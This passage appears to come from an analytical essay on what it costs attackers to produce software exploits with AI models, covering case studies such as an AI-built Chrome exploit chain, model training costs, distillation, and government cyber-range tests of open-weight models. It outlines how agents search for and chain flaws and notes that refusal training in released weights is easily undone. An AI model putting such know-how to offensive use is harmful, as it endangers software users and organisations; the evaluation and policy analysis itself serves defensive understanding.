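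One of the models, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, helped choose the target by suggesting plugins for WordPress, a program for running websites, especially plugins that handle files. Otto settled on WPIDE, which has more than 40,000 active installations and lets administrators edit and run code on their site. The model then gave Otto a term to search for in the plugin's code. Otto did not know what the term meant and followed the instructions "like directions on a map". A third party confirmed the flaw 24 hours after Otto submitted it.

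The AI cost nothing, and six hours of even a top security researcher's time would cost about $1,440. The flaw is a *cross-site request forgery*, which lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making a change the administrator did not intend. The attacker would have to lure an administrator first, so the flaw is much less powerful than one that works on any machine the attacker can reach. Otto did not expect it to become a major incident. This case is better evidence about the cost of finding flaws than about the cost of producing exploits.

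The security firm Searchlight Cyber got a more serious result from WordPress itself. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the firm asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to run code on a WordPress site without a password. The researchers adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem, allowed at most four agents and told the model to work for at least six hours. In just over ten hours, and for about $25, the model found an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a website's database, and turned it into a way to run any code on the site.

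Stories like these spread because the search succeeded. Other people may have spent $25 or six hours on WordPress, found nothing, and had no reason to write about it. The true average cost per exploit is therefore probably higher, but it could be many times higher without supporting premise 2. If only one such search in a hundred worked, the model charges would still be $2,500 per exploit.

Sean Heelan's QuickJS experiment, described in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, was more controlled. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had found a flaw in QuickJS. Heelan then asked agents running Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to exploit it in six scenarios with different defences and goals, such as opening a command line or writing a file. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

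Heelan ran each agent ten times, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run. A run that reached the limit cost about $30 with Opus 4.5, so ten would cost about $300. Most of the challenges took less than an hour. In the hardest, GPT-5.2 had to write a particular file despite a sandbox and several defences against hijacking the program, which it did by chaining seven function calls. The successful run took a little over three hours and used 50 million tokens, for about $50. Heelan was running four agents at once, so the total cost was closer to $150.

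These figures cover only the writing of exploits, not what Heelan had already spent to find the flaw. All of the roughly 40 exploits used that same flaw, so they do not amount to 40 zero-days. QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. Heelan thought models would probably manage to exploit those too, but said that nobody could be sure without spending the tokens to try.

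### A full chain for Chrome

In August 2026 the security firm XBOW combined three previously unknown flaws into an attack on Chrome, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). The attack runs code on a Windows computer as soon as the user opens a web page. One flaw was in Chrome's JavaScript engine and let the attacker control the engine's memory. Another, in how Chrome displays animated images, got past the engine's inner sandbox. The third was in Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside the main sandbox, and let the attacker run code on the computer itself. Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, its highest reward for a Chrome exploit.

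XBOW built the chain in six days, from 2 to 7 August, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The company reports AI charges of about $40,000. The agents read Chrome's source code, tested ideas, built demonstrations and drafted the exploit. People decided what to attack, gave the agents background information, questioned their findings and chose the parts for the finished chain.

One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, worked with the agents on the winning chain. Dolan-Gavitt says a full Chrome chain took a team of four about six to nine months before language models. The table below compares the two efforts at the salary of $500,000 used above, and again at $100,000 because many skilled attackers earn far less than top American researchers. The figures are based on a 260-day working year and exclude office and equipment costs.

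| | Labour | AI charges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of four, 6–9 months, at $500,000 each | $1.0–1.5 million | none | $1.0–1.5 million |
| XBOW, one person for six days, at $500,000 | $12,000 | $40,000 | $52,000 |
| Team of four, 6–9 months, at $100,000 each | $200,000–300,000 | none | $200,000–300,000 |
| XBOW, one person for six days, at $100,000 | $2,000 | $40,000 | $42,000 |

The cost falls by a factor of about 20 to 30 at the higher salary, but only five to seven at the lower one. A token costs the same wherever the buyer lives, so a model saves proportionally less for attackers whose labour was already cheap. The total doesn't depend much on Dolan-Gavitt's exact hours. Even if each working day was twice the normal length, the cost at the higher salary would be only about $63,000.

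The cost of the earlier work is more uncertain. XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. If four people worked on that chain full-time, their labour would have cost about $330,000 at the higher salary, before any AI charges. The six days came after the company had learned what worked. It had also built the exploit from interchangeable parts and kept spares. This mattered because Google already knew about one of the flaws in an earlier version, and XBOW had to replace it.

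So $52,000 is a fair estimate of what another chain costs a team that has already built one, but it is too low for a newcomer, who would also have to pay to learn how. Calif, another security team, took longer. Its *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a chain of five Chrome flaws that took three months of part-time work with Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's Codex. AI did a large share of the work, and the team earned $117,000 in rewards. One person working full-time for three months would cost $125,000 at the higher salary, so if the team put in that much time, the rewards did not cover its labour, let alone its AI charges.

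XBOW's result still seriously weakens premise 2. Chrome is one of the hardest targets that ordinary people use, and an experienced team produced a complete attack on it for about a fifth of what Google was willing to pay. A successful ransomware gang could afford that and several failed attempts. The cost would still rule out most individuals acting alone, unless they attacked something easier. A gang that had the money but nobody with the skill to guide the agents would also be unable to do it, because the $12,000 figure for labour applies only if someone like Dolan-Gavitt is available to hire.

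### Exploits for flaws that are already public

N-day exploits are cheaper than zero-days because the attacker doesn't have to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. The researchers describe two of these exploits in detail. One took half a day and cost under $1,000. The other combined two flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The researchers chose these two to show off the model's abilities, so the costs may not be typical.

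*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) provides a better average. It tested Anthropic's models on 21 flaws in the core of Windows that Microsoft had fixed in January and February 2026. Microsoft keeps the source code secret, so the models had to compare the compiled program before and after the fix, much as a real attacker would on the day of the update. Each model had three attempts at each flaw.

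Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws for about $2,200, or roughly $120 per flaw. It turned eight into exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. A working exploit therefore cost about sixteen times as much as showing that a flaw is real, which is another reason to treat the two separately. None of the other models produced a full exploit, though Claude Opus 4.8 came close, so there is no cost per exploit for them, just as there is none for the OpenBSD search.

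Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with no special expertise can turn a month of updates into working exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Their own tests took somewhat more money and time. The Windows exploits cost $15,700, and eight exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine took roughly 12 hours in a separate test. The researchers had also built the test machines and prepared the comparison of old and new code. An attacker would have to do that work once but could reuse it every month.

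Human guidance can still cost more than the model. VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* describes how Mohan Pedhapati, chief technology officer of the security company Hacktron, used Claude Opus to attack an outdated version of Chrome's underlying software that came with the chat app Discord. The work took a week, 2.3 billion tokens, $2,283 in AI charges and about 20 hours of guidance. At $240 an hour, the guidance would cost $4,800, more than twice as much as the tokens.

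Three months later, Pedhapati tried a similar exercise with newer models. Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra completed an exploit for the part of a recent version of Chrome that displays web pages, with "limited nudges". This was a smaller task than a full chain, so the experiments are not directly comparable. But the model needed much less supervision, which affects the largest cost in the earlier experiment.

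### Tokens instead of hackers

Based on the QuickJS experiment, Heelan expects that the number of exploits a group can produce will be limited by how many tokens it can use in a given time, and no longer by how many skilled people it has. Heelan calls this change the "industrialisation" of hacking.

A task must meet two conditions to become industrialised in this sense. First, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help. It needs an environment to work in, suitable tools and enough ability to learn from each attempt, or it will only repeat the same mistakes while using more tokens. Second, a program must be able to check the solution quickly and accurately without human help.

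Exploit writing meets the second condition unusually well. In the PhotoBox example, the attacker could put a secret file on a test phone where the app is not allowed to read it. If the doctored picture makes the phone reveal the file's contents, the exploit works. One of Heelan's tests similarly waited for a network connection that QuickJS has no normal way to make. If the connection arrived, the exploit had succeeded. The agent can run these tests on a copy of the target, so it can fail thousands of times without alerting the victim. Heelan notes that moving around inside a victim's network is different, because a single mistake there can reveal the attacker and end the attempt.

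Whether models meet the first condition depends on the model and the target. Heelan kept getting solutions to harder challenges by spending more, and ran out of budget before reaching the limit of what the models could do. According to Heelan, OpenAI also reported that its bug-finding project Aardvark found more and better bugs when it used more tokens. But in ExploitGym, extra hours helped Opus 4.6 almost not at all, and Mythos Preview produced no remote exploits from several thousand scans of the Linux kernel. In XBOW's case, a person still decided which pieces to join. More tokens can replace more hackers only once a model is good enough for the target, and for the best-defended software the model may still need one good hacker to direct it.

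If Heelan is right, the argument from cost is weaker but still partly holds. Skilled people are scarce and take years to train or recruit, while anyone with a credit card can buy tokens, at least where the seller allows it. At about a dollar per million, roughly what both Heelan and Pedhapati paid, $40,000 buys 40 billion tokens. A state could spend a thousand times as much and search many more products at once. Money would then determine how many exploits an attacker has and how well defended the targets are, but no longer whether the attacker has any.

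Heelan also asked AI developers to publish results of the form "we spent this many billion tokens on Firefox and got this many exploits", even if they got none. Such results would supply most of the formula's numbers for a hard target and would include failed attempts. XBOW's $40,000 is close to such a figure, but it comes from a sprint that succeeded.

### How fast the cost might fall

Xiao and colleagues expect the cost of turning a patch into an exploit to fall towards zero. A full chain could also become cheaper if token prices fell or newer models needed fewer tokens.

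The total cost would fall more slowly than the AI charges, because people's time does not get cheaper at the same rate. If the AI charges for a job like XBOW's fell tenfold, from $40,000 to $4,000, and labour stayed at $12,000, the total would fall from $52,000 to $16,000, a factor of only about three. Labour would then be most of the bill, and further savings would depend on models needing less guidance, as Pedhapati's second experiment suggests they might.

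The targets also change. Google has fixed the three flaws that XBOW used, so next year's attacker will have to find others. Defenders can use the same cheaper tokens to remove the flaws that are easiest to find. Each remaining flaw may then take more runs, so the number of runs in the formula could rise while the cost per run falls. Programs that nobody updates don't get these fixes, so attacks on them are more likely to keep getting cheaper.

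An attacker facing new defences may also need the latest and most expensive model. Last year's model is often good enough to exploit N-days in old software. It may not be good enough for a current browser, which gets a new version every few weeks, and the attacker would have to keep paying for the newest models to keep up.

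## What it costs to build a capable model

Premise 3 is that a model able to produce zero-day exploits is expensive to build. The cost of a language model depends heavily on what it can do. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a general model with two billion *parameters*, the numbers that make up a model's weights, that cost no more than $5,090 to train. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a closed model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million, almost 100,000 times as much. There is no evidence that a model as small as Puro-2B could find and exploit an unknown flaw, so the estimates for much larger models are the most relevant to this premise.

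### Where the money goes

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents and code. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Both stages run on thousands of specialised chips, and outsiders can estimate the cost of those chips better than any other part of the bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

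cost = calculations ÷ (chip's top speed per hour × share of top speed achieved) × rent per chip-hour

The cost estimate is based on chips that rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and run at 15% to 35% of their top speed in the first stage of training, and slower in reinforcement learning. The same training costs nearly five times as much at the highest rent and lowest speed as at the lowest rent and highest speed, so any estimate of this kind is rough.

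The formula covers only the *final training run*, which produces the released model. Before that run, developers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the two kinds of spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their accounts when they went public. The last column below multiplies their figures.

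| Developer | Period | All research computing | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

An estimate that counts only the final run may therefore miss three-quarters or more of the computing. The shares are uncertain, and MiniMax's share includes video models, which are no use for writing exploits. Without the video models' final runs, MiniMax's share could be as low as 12%.

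Developers also have to pay researchers. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a leading model, hardware for 47% to 67% and energy for 2% to 6%. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of the company's accounts.

Much less is public about the cost of *practice environments*. When a model learns to work as an agent, each attempt needs a simulated computer, a task and a program that checks the result. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used 51 million isolated virtual machines in this way to train its model Kimi K3. A model can attempt one task many times, so the number of different tasks was probably far smaller. The computing bill includes the cost of running the machines,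 but not of inventing the tasks, writing the checks, or buying or cleaning data.

### A leading closed model and a leading open one

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $490 million at a rent of about $2 an hour. A second method, which spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and adds the electricity, gives the same total. Both methods use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements, so their agreement doesn't confirm that number. The estimate leaves out staff, data and exploratory runs.

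Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in July 2026, but developers have said little about the size of later ones, and there is no public figure for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's spending gives some idea of the scale. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of that went on research and development. If a tenth of the research computing went to final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, those runs cost at least $450 million in six months, spread over several models. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs have kept rising, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts them at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter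 alone.

Weaker models cost much less to train. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", according to Epoch AI. It is older than every model whose exploits appear above.

The best-known figure for an open-weight model is $4.6 million, which the press reported in November 2025 as the cost of training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that this was "not an official number" and that the true cost was hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). If the final run did cost $4.6 million and Moonshot divided its spending like the three developers in the table, its research computing would have cost between $20 million and $48 million, not counting salaries.

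Moonshot does not seem to have published a cost for Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. K3 has three trillion parameters, far more than K2, so it probably cost a good deal more. Z.ai's accounts are firmer evidence of what a serious Chinese developer spends. They record $216 million for a single year of research computing, which ended before the open-weight models of 2026 appeared.

Premise 3 therefore holds for anyone who wants to build a near-frontier model from scratch. Doing so costs at least tens of millions of dollars, and more likely hundreds of millions, which is too much for nearly every criminal group. Epoch AI's 2024 study predicted that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 and become "too expensive for all but the most well-funded organizations".

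An attacker, however, needs only a model good enough for the target, not the largest one. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability has been falling. At the low end, Puro-2B's developers set out to match a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba had published in 2024, on a budget one person could afford. Near the top, Moonshot claims that K3's design delivers 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of computing, and it has published some of its training software, The Decoder reports. Later developers can use both the design and the software. If costs keep falling, a model equal to the Mythos Preview of April 2026 will become affordable to more organisations each year, though the best-defended software will also improve.

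### Whether a model for exploits alone would be cheaper

Commercial models can translate French, summarise contracts and answer medical questions, none of which an attacker needs. How much an attacker could save by building a much smaller model that only writes exploits depends on whether exploit writing is a separate skill.

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview learned to write exploits through general improvements rather than explicit training, which suggests that a sufficiently strong general model doesn't need special training to do so. Special training might still be useful, and it might let a smaller model write exploits too. Mythos Preview had probably also read a great deal about security, because large collections of text and code from the internet contain descriptions of flaws and working exploits even if nobody selects for them.

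Moonshot has come closer to a direct test. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, and said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and practice environments while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on an unpublished in-house test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

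The filtered model kept about nine-tenths of the unfiltered model's score, which supports the view that most of the skill comes from general training. But it failed 19% of the test, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%, so the removed data did help. Nobody outside Moonshot knows what the tasks were, so outsiders can't tell which ones the filtered model could no longer do. If they were the hardest, the loss matters more for zero-days than the average score suggests.

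The comparison may also understate the value of the data. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). If K3 had learned about exploits from its own training data, K3.1 Pro would have inherited some of that knowledge, and leaving the data out of the later training could not remove it. A model trained without such data from the start might do worse than 81%.

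Even so, K3.1 Pro was much better than K3 at cyber tasks. Franzen cites results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which the score on one cyber test rose from 58% to 95% and the firm's broader cyber index rose from 41% to 64%. The score on Terminal-Bench, which tests general work at a computer's command line, rose from 13% to 67%. Cyber ability improved along with general ability even though Moonshot had tried to hold it back. One would expect this if exploit writing depends mainly on reading code, using tools and recovering from mistakes.

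Some evidence favours special training. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) further trained a published model with eight billion parameters, a tiny fraction of K3's size, on a cleaned collection of public exploits. The quality of its exploits improved by over 42.5%, and with a simple method for rejecting poor answers it rivalled some commercial models.

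The task was much easier than making a zero-day exploit. The model received a description of a known flaw and wrote one draft of an exploit, which another language model graded against eight criteria. A draft can score well and still fail when run. Chen and colleagues also found that public exploits were often incomplete or lacked instructions for running them, so the data needed a lot of preparation. The result suggests that specialized data can make a small model more useful against known flaws, but it is little evidence of whether such a model could find new ones.

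On this evidence, a developer who built a narrow exploit-writing model from scratch would still have to pay for most of the general ability to understand software. The developer could save money by leaving out things like images and foreign languages, but nobody has shown that those make up a large part of the cost. Starting from an existing general model would be much cheaper.

### Building on someone else's model

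One way to do this is *further training*, in which a developer takes published weights and continues training them on new data or tasks. The original developer has already paid for the expensive first stage, so the second developer pays only for the additional training. K3.1 Pro shows how much further training can achieve, though Moonshot made it with its own staff and equipment and has not said what it cost.

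Outsiders can also train the largest open-weight models further. Applied Compute, an American company, does this with K3 and says changes to its software cut the number of chips needed for each working copy in training by about 40%. This training still takes a lot of hardware, because a model with three trillion parameters needs many chips just to hold its weights and the records kept about them during training. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this expense by choosing a small model, but had to accept its limits.

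Further training also weakens Moonshot's precaution, because someone with suitable data could try to teach K3.1 Pro what the company left out. Restoring the same data would be expected to add at most the missing 9.5 points on Moonshot's own test. An outsider might recover less, because Moonshot's practice environments are probably better than any they could assemble.

A second cheap route is *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities are the same ones*, Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's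 own figures, and it competes with all three companies.

If the count of 13 million exchanges is right, and each used 10,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, MiniMax's data would have cost $1.3 million, less than 1% of what the company spent on research computing in a year. The distiller still has to train a model on the answers, but it can skip many of the experiments that the leading developer needed to find out what works.

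Denain and Wu looked for signs of this saving. A developer that copies others should spend less on exploration, so final training runs should make up a larger share of its computing. MiniMax's share is larger than OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think that estimates for three companies, with wide margins of error, are not enough to settle the question.

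Distillation might not copy every skill equally well. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, it did not manage to run its own code through any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, although it came close to the leading American models on popular general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters could explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The filters block advanced requests about hacking, so if K3 was distilled from Claude, it would have learned a lot about programming from Claude's answers but almost nothing about exploits. The government testers had switched off such filters on the American models, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

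If that is correct, safeguards on a closed model also slow its imitators, and a cheap copy replaces an expensive original less fully than general tests suggest. But Kratsios made an accusation, and The Decoder's argument shows only that K3's scores are consistent with it. The same outlet later reported that K3 also lagged far behind in mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block. A gap in both subjects looks more like a general weakness on the hardest problems, perhaps because copying answers teaches a model less than solving problems does.

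The explanation also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. If skill at writing exploits comes from general coding skill, a model that had really acquired Claude's coding skill should also have acquired some of its skill with exploits. K3's later improvement also casts doubt on the explanation, because further training raised its cyber scores sharply within about three months, even with the cyber data removed. Moonshot overcame whatever held K3 back in July without great expense, at least on the tests that Artificial Analysis uses.

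### Dividing the cost among exploits

In the formula *F*/*n* + *c* from the statement of the argument, *F*/*n* is what training adds to the price of an exploit. Here *c* is $52,000, the estimate for XBOW's Chrome chain at the higher salary. The table uses three values of *F*: $30 million, which is about what MiniMax or Z.ai spent on final runs in a year; the estimate for Grok 4; and OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. These are only examples of scale, since nobody has shown that those models could build such a chain.

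| Fixed cost | 10 exploits | 1,000 exploits | 100,000 exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $3.05 million each | $82,000 each | $52,300 each |
| $490 million | $49.1 million each | $542,000 each | $56,900 each |
| $5 billion | $500 million each | $5.05 million each | $102,000 each |

Training accounts for almost the whole cost of making ten exploits but very little of the cost of making 100,000, unless the model cost billions. For a $490 million model, training costs as much as everything else combined at about 9,400 exploits, far more than any buyer is known to have collected. Spread over the 207 exploits in RAND's study, training that model would add $2.4 million to the cost of each. An organisation that built a model only to make exploits for its own use would therefore pay much more per exploit than human researchers used to cost, which even a state would find hard to justify.

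For general-purpose models, dividing the training cost by the number of exploits is arithmetically correct but misleading about what an attacker has to pay. Almost none of that cost exists because of exploits, since developers build these models to sell to programmers, offices and the public, and would spend the same amount if nobody ever used one for an attack.

An attacker who rents a model contributes a little to the fixed cost through the price of tokens. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion. Downing reports that the company spent under $3 billion, less than a third of its computing bill, on serving customers. On average, customers paid more than five times what the computing for their requests cost, and the rest helped pay for research, staff and future models. If OpenAI's prices work in a similar way, XBOW's $40,000 in AI charges already included a share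 of the training cost, and adding *F*/*n* would count that share twice.

Investors cover the costs that developers' revenue does not. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, but it still made an operating loss of $693 million over the first half of the year. Investors cover a far larger share of spending at the Chinese developers. Z.ai earned $27 million in the first half of 2025 and spent $312 million, so its investors paid for most of the work behind models that other people can download for free.

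## Using published or stolen model weights

Premise 4 is that an attacker must build a capable model because other people's models are out of reach. Someone who downloads published weights or steals private ones gets a finished model without paying to train it. For that attacker, premise 4 holds only if the available weights are too weak to make zero-day exploits. Published weights matter more than stolen ones because anyone can download them. In December 2026, AISI found that one open-weight model broke into simulated company networks about as well as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5. It is much less clear whether that model is as good at making new exploits.

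### What publishing weights removes

If a closed model's filters miss a request to attack PhotoBox, the developer can improve them the next day, and it can withdraw the model if it proves too dangerous. Governments can also use this control. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

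De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that this control disappears once people can run the model on their own machines. Users can also switch off watermarks, the hidden patterns that would identify a model's output, which makes it harder for investigators to link an attack to a particular model. The loss of control is permanent because people can keep copying the weights once they are published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, TechInformed reports, but a licence doesn't stop people who are willing to break it.

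Refusals are the only safeguard that comes with the weights, because the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. AISI warns that anyone who has the weights can often undo this training easily. In the government tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly when asked to work out how a compiled program functions, but this barely affected the results. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits.

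This privacy also has legitimate uses. A company can run an open-weight model on confidential code without sending any of it to the model's developer. Some sellers cater to criminals who want the same privacy. De Gregorio mentions Xanthorox AI, a hacking model designed to run on private machines, which appeared on darknet forums in early 2025.

### The open-weight lag in July 2026

The *open-weight lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI estimates this lag by giving both kinds of model the same tests, finding the closed model whose results are most similar to the open-weight model's, and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it published results for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

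Most of the evidence came from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, taking programs apart and breaking weak encryption. AISI considered 18 of them suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

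AISI also used *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks for testing whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber tasks even when it was new.

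From these results, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the ranges because it had fewer of them. A model may also stall halfway through a range because it struggles to follow a long plan, rather than because it is bad at hacking.

A four-month lag can mean a large difference in ability if closed models improved a lot in those months, as they did here. GLM-5.2 had caught up with Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6, was far better at writing exploits. AISI said its July estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

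### What the open-weight models cost to use

AISI compared costs using the prices that each developer advertises.

| Measure | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens on a cyber range | Opus 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46 |
| 100 million tokens on a cyber range | Opus 4.5, about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 |
| One short task | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
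| One short task | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 |

V4-Pro cost about 45 times less per task than Opus 4.5. Forty billion tokens would cost $40,000 at a dollar per million, but less than $500 at V4-Pro's price on the range.

The comparison for short tasks covers only those that both models solved every time, so it doesn't show how the models compare on harder ones. V4-Pro was extremely cheap on The Last Ones but did not get very far. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have been different. Where V4-Pro is good enough, Premise 2 is weaker than the $40,000 figure for XBOW's Chrome chain suggests, but there is no evidence that V4-Pro could have built that chain.

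### Kimi K3 and the missing exploits

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. On ExploitBench, which uses known Chrome flaws, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

K3 could still succeed occasionally despite scoring zero. If its true success rate on flaws like these were 7%, it would score zero about one time in twenty. But a model with a rate anywhere near the leading closed models' 49% would almost never score zero, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

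K3 was closer to the leaders on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it six and seven times in ten. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

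Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar difference between kinds of task, based on tests of a copy of K3 that the company ran itself. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly tested model had solved any of them by the end of 2025. K3 was also good at adapting public exploit techniques, and it solved several short tasks involving browsers and corrupted memory. But it had no verified successes in open-ended research on real software. It made progress on some targets but never got from a suspected flaw to a proven effect.

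The tests of K3 therefore supported premise 4 for well-defended software. Anyone would soon be able to download a model that could attack simple networks and reuse other people's exploits, but the tests had not shown that it could make a new one.

### Level with a restricted model

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. AISI did not need to modify or jailbreak K3.1 Pro, because the released model refused none of the tasks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was tested with its safeguards switched off.

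*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the "Doing Life" range as a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside that network. In the "Doing Life Advanced" range, the model starts outside without a password and can reach only a website that the testers deliberately left vulnerable. The "Zero Energy" range has no planted attack path, and reviewers had checked that there was no known way in.

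| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (23 steps) | 3 of 10 attempts, reaching step 20 on average | 2 of 10 attempts, reaching step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced (23 steps) | 1 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 attempts, reaching step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 attempts | 0 of 12 attempts |

K3.1 Pro's narrow lead is not meaningful with so few attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between 7% and 65%, so the test could miss a considerable difference between the models. AISI claims only that the two models perform comparably.

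Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in model charges. If failed attempts cost the same, the total cost per success, including failures, was about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Even a teenager could afford either amount. Martin notes that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

The lag was about four and a half months from the release of Mythos 5 in June to the announcement of K3.1 Pro, or about five months to the publication of its weights. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held, although the models arriving after it are now much more capable. Mythos 5 was not the best closed model by December; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already broken into Zero Energy.

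### Breaking into a network and making an exploit

Models that do equally well on a cyber range may not be equally good at making zero-day exploits. On both Doing Life ranges, the testers had planted a path of weaknesses through the network, and the model had to find them, use them in the right order and keep track of what it had gained. That is most of what a real intruder does, but it doesn't require discovering a flaw that nobody knows about.

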